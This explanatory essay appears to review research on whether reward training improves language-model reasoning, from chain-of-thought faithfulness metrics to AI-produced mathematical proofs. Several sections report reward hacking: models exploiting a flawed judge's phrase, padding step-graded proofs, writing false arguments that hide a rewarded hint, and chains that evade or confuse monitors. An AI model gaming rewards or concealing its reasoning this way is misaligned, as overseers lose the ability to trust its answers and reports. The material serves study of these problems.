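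An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Training with it can also make the reasoning sounder, but Wen and colleagues found that a model trained this way still reached many of its correct answers through flawed reasoning.

### Chains of thought that stop mattering

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought and whether a reader could recover the answer from it.

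For the first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut the chain off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and made the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability it then gives to its original answer, and $p_T$ is the probability after the full chain, then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. If the model gives its answer 90% from the start, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 10% until the last few tokens and then jumps to 90%, CIR is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms).

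For the second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), they deleted the answer from the chain and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out from the rest, once with the question and once without. A chain scores 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they don't.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound, since a clear chain that leads to a wrong answer can still score 1 for sufficiency. CIR also penalizes checking. A model that finds its answer in the first tenth of a chain and spends the rest verifying it gets a low score, even if it needed that first tenth to find the answer.

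Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym, a collection of tasks that programs can score. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 and ended below 0.1 on 18, while SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Two other sizes of Qwen and a small Llama model also showed no reliable improvement, though SR generally rose in the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters.

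On puzzles about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model got more answers right while its written reasoning shrank to vague plans with no intermediate grids. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, the Llama model eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

To test whether such chains contributed anything, the researchers trained further copies to answer directly, without a chain of thought. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies scored about 5 points higher on average than the ones that wrote chains. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the copies that wrote chains scored 18 points higher.

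Reward therefore seems to strengthen written reasoning when writing raises the chance of a right answer, and to let it weaken when the model can answer without it. Hard mathematics is an example of the first case. When Yu and colleagues repeated the training on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues more generally that reward training can make reasoning easier to monitor without being designed to. The MATH result fits that view, but the forty puzzles show that it is not safe to assume reward training will have this effect.

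### Two repairs

A few examples helped a lot. Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to write step-by-step solutions to eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning without the final answers, then trained it with rewards as before.

| Examples copied before reward training | CIR at the end (approx.) | SR at the end (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
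| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The examples helped here, although DeepSeek's researchers had suspected that examples would limit what reward training could find. However, these examples came from a much stronger model, not from people.

The other repair, which needs no examples, was to add CIR or SR to the reward, with the same weight as the score for the answer. Raising one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its chain, so the researchers also scored the chains with any restatement of the question removed, and the improvement remained. The extra reward doesn't help a model solve problems it almost never solves, because it adds no information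 about the task.

Accuracy hardly changed, so these models could reach similar scores whether or not their written chains mattered. A rising score is therefore poor evidence that the written reasoning has improved.

### How much of the text does the model need?

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, thinks it is a mistake to read these texts as reasoning at all. His group's position paper at a 2026 machine learning conference has the title *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* sets out his case, along with several experiments that support it:

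- Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer.
- A model that the group trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote invalid ones before right answers.
- Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could do the work of a readable chain.
- A 2025 study from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Deleting half of the steps barely lowered accuracy.

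Kambhampati accepts that the models work, but hypothesizes that they do something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls approximate retrieval. In his view, the extra text makes a useful continuation more likely, much as mumbling related words can jog a person's memory, and the text's meaning may be incidental.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses much of the critical research. He told Quanta that one well-known result, from Apple, was due to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He may be right, but outsiders can't check whether the newest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ, because the companies don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. Outsiders mostly have to test smaller open models instead.

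A better reply is that a step can be useful even when deleting it doesn't change the answer. Deleting a check that finds no mistake does no harm, but the same check matters when there is a mistake. People also often include redundant steps in their working. And if 30% to 60% of steps have almost no effect on the answer, 40% to 70% still affect it.

Experiments that vary the content of the chains also show that it often matters. Yu's models did 18 points better with chains than without on the tasks where the chains scored well. In the Countdown experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, meaningless filler didn't help Llama the way real examples did, but examples with wrong answers helped as much as those with correct answers. The latter finding is consistent with Kambhampati's results with swapped chains.

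The chain is much harder to defend as a full record of what produced the answer. Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

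Even an incomplete record can be useful to someone looking for misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a monitor that reads the chain does better in practical settings than one given only the model's actions, and that longer chains usually reveal more. But in a simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full chain. Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the number of cases or the reason the extra text made the monitor worse.

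A model's chain of thought may describe a new strategy or include a phrase such as "aha", but this doesn't prove that the model used that strategy. When comparing training on rewards with training on human examples, higher accuracy on new problems is better evidence of an improvement, although it can't show how the model solved them.

### Mixed languages

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* attributes R1-Zero's mixing of languages to pretraining text that was mostly Chinese and English and to a reward that did not discourage mixing them.

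DeepSeek's researchers tested R1's added reward for keeping to one language by running reward training with and without it on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. The added reward kept the language of the model's written reasoning consistent, while training without it led to steadily more mixing of languages. The model trained with it did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in programming.

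Keeping the chains readable therefore reduced performance only slightly, at least in this model. If mixing Chinese and English were a much better way to think than anything in human writing, suppressing it should have hurt performance more. The small loss in programming is consistent with mixing having a modest advantage.

However, a correct solution receives the same outcome reward whether it is written in clear English or private shorthand. Under the formula for the optimal policy, English stays common only because pretraining made it common. If shorthand succeeded slightly more often, perhaps because it fits more work within the token limit, repeated training would make it more common, as it did with the rare method B.

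Yet the chains of thought that outsiders can read are still mostly in ordinary language. Reward training may be too weak to take a model that far from its pretraining, or ordinary language with mathematical notation may already suit a network that learned from it. Human specialists often invent terms and symbols but seldom a new grammar, so new shorthand within English seems more likely than a new language.

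### Reasoning that models don't write down

A model can also work something out while computing a single token, without writing any steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining. Models whose base versions predicted text better (had lower perplexity) solved problems better without a chain of thought, and some changes in network design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could instead increase a model's control over what its chain of thought shows.

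The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for how hard a model is to monitor, and they expect monitoring through chains of thought to get harder as models improve. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests the models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading a monitor.

Together with Yu's results, this suggests that written reasoning may stop contributing to the answer on more and more tasks. As pretraining improves, models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, though they would still need to do so for harder ones. On the problems they can answer directly, an outcome reward does little to keep the written reasoning useful.

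OpenAI's figures show that base-model perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. If so, reward training probably accounts for much of that progress, but the figures don't distinguish its effect from that of fine-tuning on examples. A change in how the models divide text into tokens may also have distorted the figures.

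### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

In most of the cases so far, the reward accurately measured whether the answer was correct and measured nothing else. A reward can also be faulty, and a model can then raise its score by exploiting the fault instead of doing the task better. Researchers call this reward hacking.

DeepSeek trained a language model using a learned reward model, a neural network that scored answers for helpfulness. As training went on, the scores kept rising while the language model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The reward model made systematic errors, and training reinforced answers that scored well because of them.

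Reward training spreads a rare exploit the same way it spreads a rare good method. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems, and a judge accepts every right solution and only 1% of wrong ones. The judge's one flaw is that it accepts anything containing a certain confident phrase, which the model uses in one attempt in 1,000.

The judge accepts every attempt that contains the phrase and 10.9% of the others, so each round of retraining on accepted attempts multiplies the odds of the phrase by about 9. After four rounds, 88% of attempts contain it. The average score rises from 11% to 89%, but the model still solves only 10% of the problems. So a judge that rejects 99% of ordinary wrong solutions can become almost useless once a model is trained on its verdicts.

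Grading each step of an answer, instead of only the whole, would help with the credit assignment problem. DeepSeek tried such graders, called process reward models, but abandoned them in large-scale training for three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to produce in bulk. Third, using a learned grader leads to reward hacking. For instance, if the grader adds up its step scores, a model can raise its total by padding a solution with trivial correct steps. Developers therefore have to keep retraining the grader, which takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still found the graders useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

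A simple answer check is harder to fool, but only if the answer key is right. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. Exame reports that the models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead of mentioning the hint, so their written reasoning concealed the shortcut that earned the reward.

DeepSeek's researchers considered rewards robust if they came from a fixed rule or from a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one. The language model works well when the correct answer is a phrase or a sentence, but less well for long or open-ended writing, where people disagree about what is correct.

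They warn that training only by reward risks reward hacking on tasks without a clear goal, so they kept supervised fine-tuning on examples for tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. They described both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as indispensable. Their argument that copying people holds a model back therefore applies only where a reliable reward exists.

### Training without an answer checker

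Some newer methods try to extend reward training to these other tasks. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference answer but no worked reasoning and no program to check the model's answer. The model writes a chain of thought, and the reward depends on how probable the reference answer is after that chain. A chain is rewarded only if it makes the reference answer more probable than an empty chain does, so the reward includes a version of what CIR measures.

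How the reward weights tokens matters a great deal. A plain average over the answer's tokens mostly reflects easy tokens, such as common words, and it led one earlier method to produce short, repetitive chains. The version that did best overall weights each token by $-\log c$, where $c$ is the token's probability without a chain. A gain of a given size counts about 22 times as much on a token with $c = 0.1$ as on one with $c = 0.9$.

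The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 200,000 questions with answers and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the same data. Over nine tests, the new method averaged 56.2, compared with 46.0 for fine-tuning and 50.8 for the best earlier method of this kind. On the GSM8K word problems, the new method scored 76.0 and fine-tuning scored 29.0. On two tests of factual questions, the difference was less than one point.

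All nine tests have answers that a program or a fixed rule can check, so the results don't show that the method improves essays or advice. The fine-tuned copy also had no examples of reasoning to learn from, which makes the comparison similar to STaR's. And the method still relies partly on imitation, because it rewards the model's own reasoning but also trains the model to reproduce the reference answer. An excellent answer in different words would get no reward.

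Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, avoid the need for reference answers by turning the task into a game. Several copies of a model summarise the same report, but one of them, the "spy", receives a version with key passages masked. The players then read all the summaries and vote on which copy is the spy. The program has a record of which copy is the spy, so it can score the votes exactly. Players lose reward when others suspect them, which encourages complete and coherent summaries. The same game works for stories.

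After this training, Qwen3-8B beat its untrained version in 75.4% of comparisons in summarising and 77.3% in creative writing, with GPT-4o as the judge. In a blind test on 400 pieces of creative writing, ten doctoral students also preferred the trained model's work, 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on another, according to 机器之心's *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026).

The game still relies on a learned judge, though. A program can verify whether a vote identified the spy, but the reward for writing depends on the votes, and the researchers describe that part of the algorithm as non-verifiable. Training the voters against a known fact should make them harder to fool than a fixed judge. But that fact is who had the masked text, and a story can use everything in its prompt and still be dull. The researchers also didn't include a copy trained on good human writing in their comparisons, so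 the results can't show whether the game teaches a model to write better than human examples would.

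## Evidence from mathematics at and beyond the human frontier

A new proof by a model isn't enough to show that reinforcement learning teaches models to reason better than human examples do. The model can't have copied the whole proof, but imitation can also produce something new by combining what different people knew. We therefore can't tell from the proof alone which part of the training produced it. This section starts with AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for olympiad mathematics, because DeepMind has published its training in detail.

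### How AlphaProof learned

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The player works in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A position consists of the statements still to prove and the facts available for proving them. A move is a "tactic", a short command that changes the position. The player loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher.

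A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. As in AlphaGo Zero, these outputs guide a tree search. A tactic expected to finish the proof scores 1, and one expected to leave ten more steps scores about 0.90 ($0.99^{10}$). If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, every part needs a proof, so the search favours the part that looks hardest.

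The network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. In the main stage, it tried to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had produced by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, usually in several versions. Mistranslated statements did little harm because the system could still try to prove or disprove them. It practised mostly on new problems and on those it solved only some of the time.

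AlphaProof's network learned to imitate the tactics in proofs that the search had found and Lean had accepted, but not those in failed attempts. This method is close to STaR with a tree search added. Human-written steps from Mathlib also made up 10% of the training data throughout the main stage, according to the supplement from Hubert and colleagues.

### What each part contributed

The most informative test compares versions of the network saved at different points in the main stage. With 300 search simulations per problem, the final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search, so the performance curves didn't cross as they did in the study by Yue and colleagues. This is good evidence that training on its own checked proofs took AlphaProof beyond what the earlier networks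 could reach in practice.

AlphaProof's store of self-generated proof steps held up to 60 million, about 200 times as many as the human collection, so its results aren't evidence that its own proofs taught the network better than human ones would have. Hubert and colleagues also report no run without human proofs, so we can't tell how much AlphaProof needed them.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after it receives the question. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof trains on these and the original. Gemini learns what makes a variant useful from 791 examples, which follow the kind of advice mathematicians give their students. The table shows results on 258 past IMO problems and 189 problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. A TPU is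 one of Google's AI chips.

| Method and computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Scores were much higher with training on variants, but the last row also used 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning. Between the first two rows, search gained about four points for every tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, 500 TPU-days of search would have reached about 56% on the IMO problems and 53% on the Putnam ones, not far below the scores for training on variants. Search may well level off before that point.

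Results also varied by subject. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the IMO problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. The translation into Lean was also least accurate in combinatorics, where it was right a third of the time, compared with about four-fifths in algebra. Poorer practice problems may explain part of the difference.

Some of its proofs use quite ordinary methods. One IMO problem from 2020 gives four positive numbers $a \ge b \ge c \ge d$ that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

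$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1.$$

AlphaProof starts the proof the way people usually do, by applying the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to show that $a^a b^b c^c d^d$ is at most $a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2$. It then passes the rest to one of Lean's automatic solvers for inequalities, with a few hints.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze the system before the 2024 IMO problems came out, so it can't have copied their solutions. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Four of these required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof then refuted most of the wrong ones, though the share was 99% on problem 1 and only 7% on problem 6.

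After training for two to three days on variants of each problem, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including problem 6, which only five contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

The result shows that a system can solve hard new problems without having seen their solutions. It doesn't show that AlphaProof is better than people, since some students solved problem 6 in an afternoon. Hubert and colleagues also point out that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research often requires new ones.

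### From hard problems to open ones

General-purpose models have since solved much harder problems. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That score rules out a ceiling at the level of competition mathematics. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can solve problems that specialists can't.

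Open problems provide that test. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released solutions to two central ones in linear programming, the study of how to find the best point in a region with flat sides, such as the cheapest mix of foods that meets several dietary limits. The simplex method, a classic algorithm for this, walks along the region's edges from corner to corner. OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that the shortest such walk between any two corners never needs more steps than some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions.

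Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true, and that most wouldn't have bet either way. The mathematician Gil Kalai recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that he organised an open online collaboration in 2010 to settle it. The model therefore couldn't have learned from the literature whether the conjecture was true. It also couldn't have found a counterexample by testing shapes one at a time, because the smallest one in the proof has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, according to an AI's estimate that Huiberts passes on.

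The second result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Its number of arithmetic steps doesn't grow with the number of digits in the input, as it could in earlier polynomial-time methods. The result consists of an explicit procedure and a proof of how fast it runs, so a lucky guess between true and false can't explain it.

In December, DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If $\sqrt{-5}$ counts as a number, for instance, 6 is both $2 \times 3$ and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$. An object called the class group measures how far a system is from having unique factorization. Cohen and Lenstra predicted in 1984 that, in systems built from the square root of a negative number, the class group has an average of exactly 2 elements that give the identity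 when raised to the power $\ell$, for each odd prime $\ell$.

Mathematicians had proved this for $\ell = 3$ in 1971, but for $\ell = 5$ they couldn't even show that the average stays finite (新智元, *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证*, 2026). The best bound, from 2000, let the average grow roughly like the fourth root of the systems' size. At a size of $10^{12}$, that allows an average of about 1,000, ignoring constants, while the true average is 2. The new proof therefore can't be a small improvement on a published bound.

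### The Riemann hypothesis and the question of novelty

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. It implies a limit on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its predicted value. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields.

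The proof involves a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established technique that turns a highly symmetric function on one mathematical group into a similar function on another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of making the chain as long as the square root of $X$, a quantity in the argument. So at least one of the main tools is old, and the question is whether the proof uses it in a new way.

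Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis, used many things people had toyed with but never managed to put together. The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis looked completely different to him, but that was a first impression of 17 million lines of Lean code.

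Experts have had longer to study an earlier result. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs of points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. It used ideas well known in algebraic number theory that nobody had expected to matter in geometry, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper for a leading journal without hesitation.

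This combines known methods in a new way, much as small models compose skills, but on a far larger scale. It also meets Tao's second condition, a new connection between fields, which mathematicians value highly when people find one.

The Riemann hypothesis may not have been beyond human reach either. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI and had shown it to colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement.

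### Dividing the credit

Pretraining, reward training, search, teams of agents and human guidance may all have contributed to these results. A laboratory could measure how much reward training contributed by giving two versions of a model, one with it and one without, the same problem, tools and amount of computing. No laboratory seems to have published such a test on an open problem.

AI companies often don't publish even basic facts about how they got their results. OpenAI didn't name the model behind its Hirsch result or disclose the computing time, the prompt or how much its researchers steered the work, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). DeepMind's proof came from two systems of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, with one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Alpöge says that he steered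 Claude towards promising approaches for about six weeks and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

In September, OpenAI announced that thousands of agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, accused the company of copying an unusual approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having access to their work (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). If Buckmaster is right, much of the solution came from a human idea. Even if he is wrong, we don't know what the agents contributed beyond what a single model could do.

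DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof and a shared pool of partial proofs, solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Erdős. The team later tried a much simpler version, in which Gemini writes steps, Lean checks them and Gemini tries again. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, this version also proved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest. So these proofs didn't require AlphaProof's specialised training or its tree search. The comparison can't show how much of Gemini's own ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from imitating human examples, because both versions use the same model.

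A checker can also make up for a model's low reliability. In December 2025, DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 open Erdős problems, and only 6.5% of its answers were useful, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. If such answers are written as formal proofs, Lean can automatically pick out the correct ones.

Suppose a long proof consists of 1,000 smaller results, and a base model proves each one in 1% of its attempts. If Lean checks each result separately, the model needs about 100,000 attempts to finish the proof. If reward training raises the success rate to 50%, it needs about 2,000. Both models can finish, but without separate checks neither would have any real chance. A model can therefore prove a theorem that is new to mathematics even if reward training only sharpened abilities that the base model already had.

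The example assumes that someone has already chosen the 1,000 results. Lean can confirm that each one is true, but not whether together they lead to a larger result. A better strategy would matter most in choosing the results, and none of these projects has published a test of where the skill to choose them came from.

### Proof and understanding

Twenty-five Fields Medalists discussed a related problem in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that Tao posted on his blog in September. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress because whoever solved it almost certainly had a new insight, which others could then learn, simplify and teach. The medalists warn that mass-producing verdicts on whether statements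 are true or false could damage the field.

If they are right that solving a famous problem no longer guarantees a new insight, these theorems are weaker evidence that reward has led a model to a better way to reason. A proof checker rewards any valid proof, even one that gives no insight. AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic favours short proofs, but several of the proofs DeepMind published pack so much into each tactic that they are very hard to follow.

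Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at DeepMind, replied that standards of understanding have always changed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof thousands of pages long that no one person can fully absorb. It may likewise take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces. The precedent is fair, but people understood each part of the classification when they wrote it. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all the arguments in his own proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and researchers are now trying to turn the code into explanations specialists can follow.
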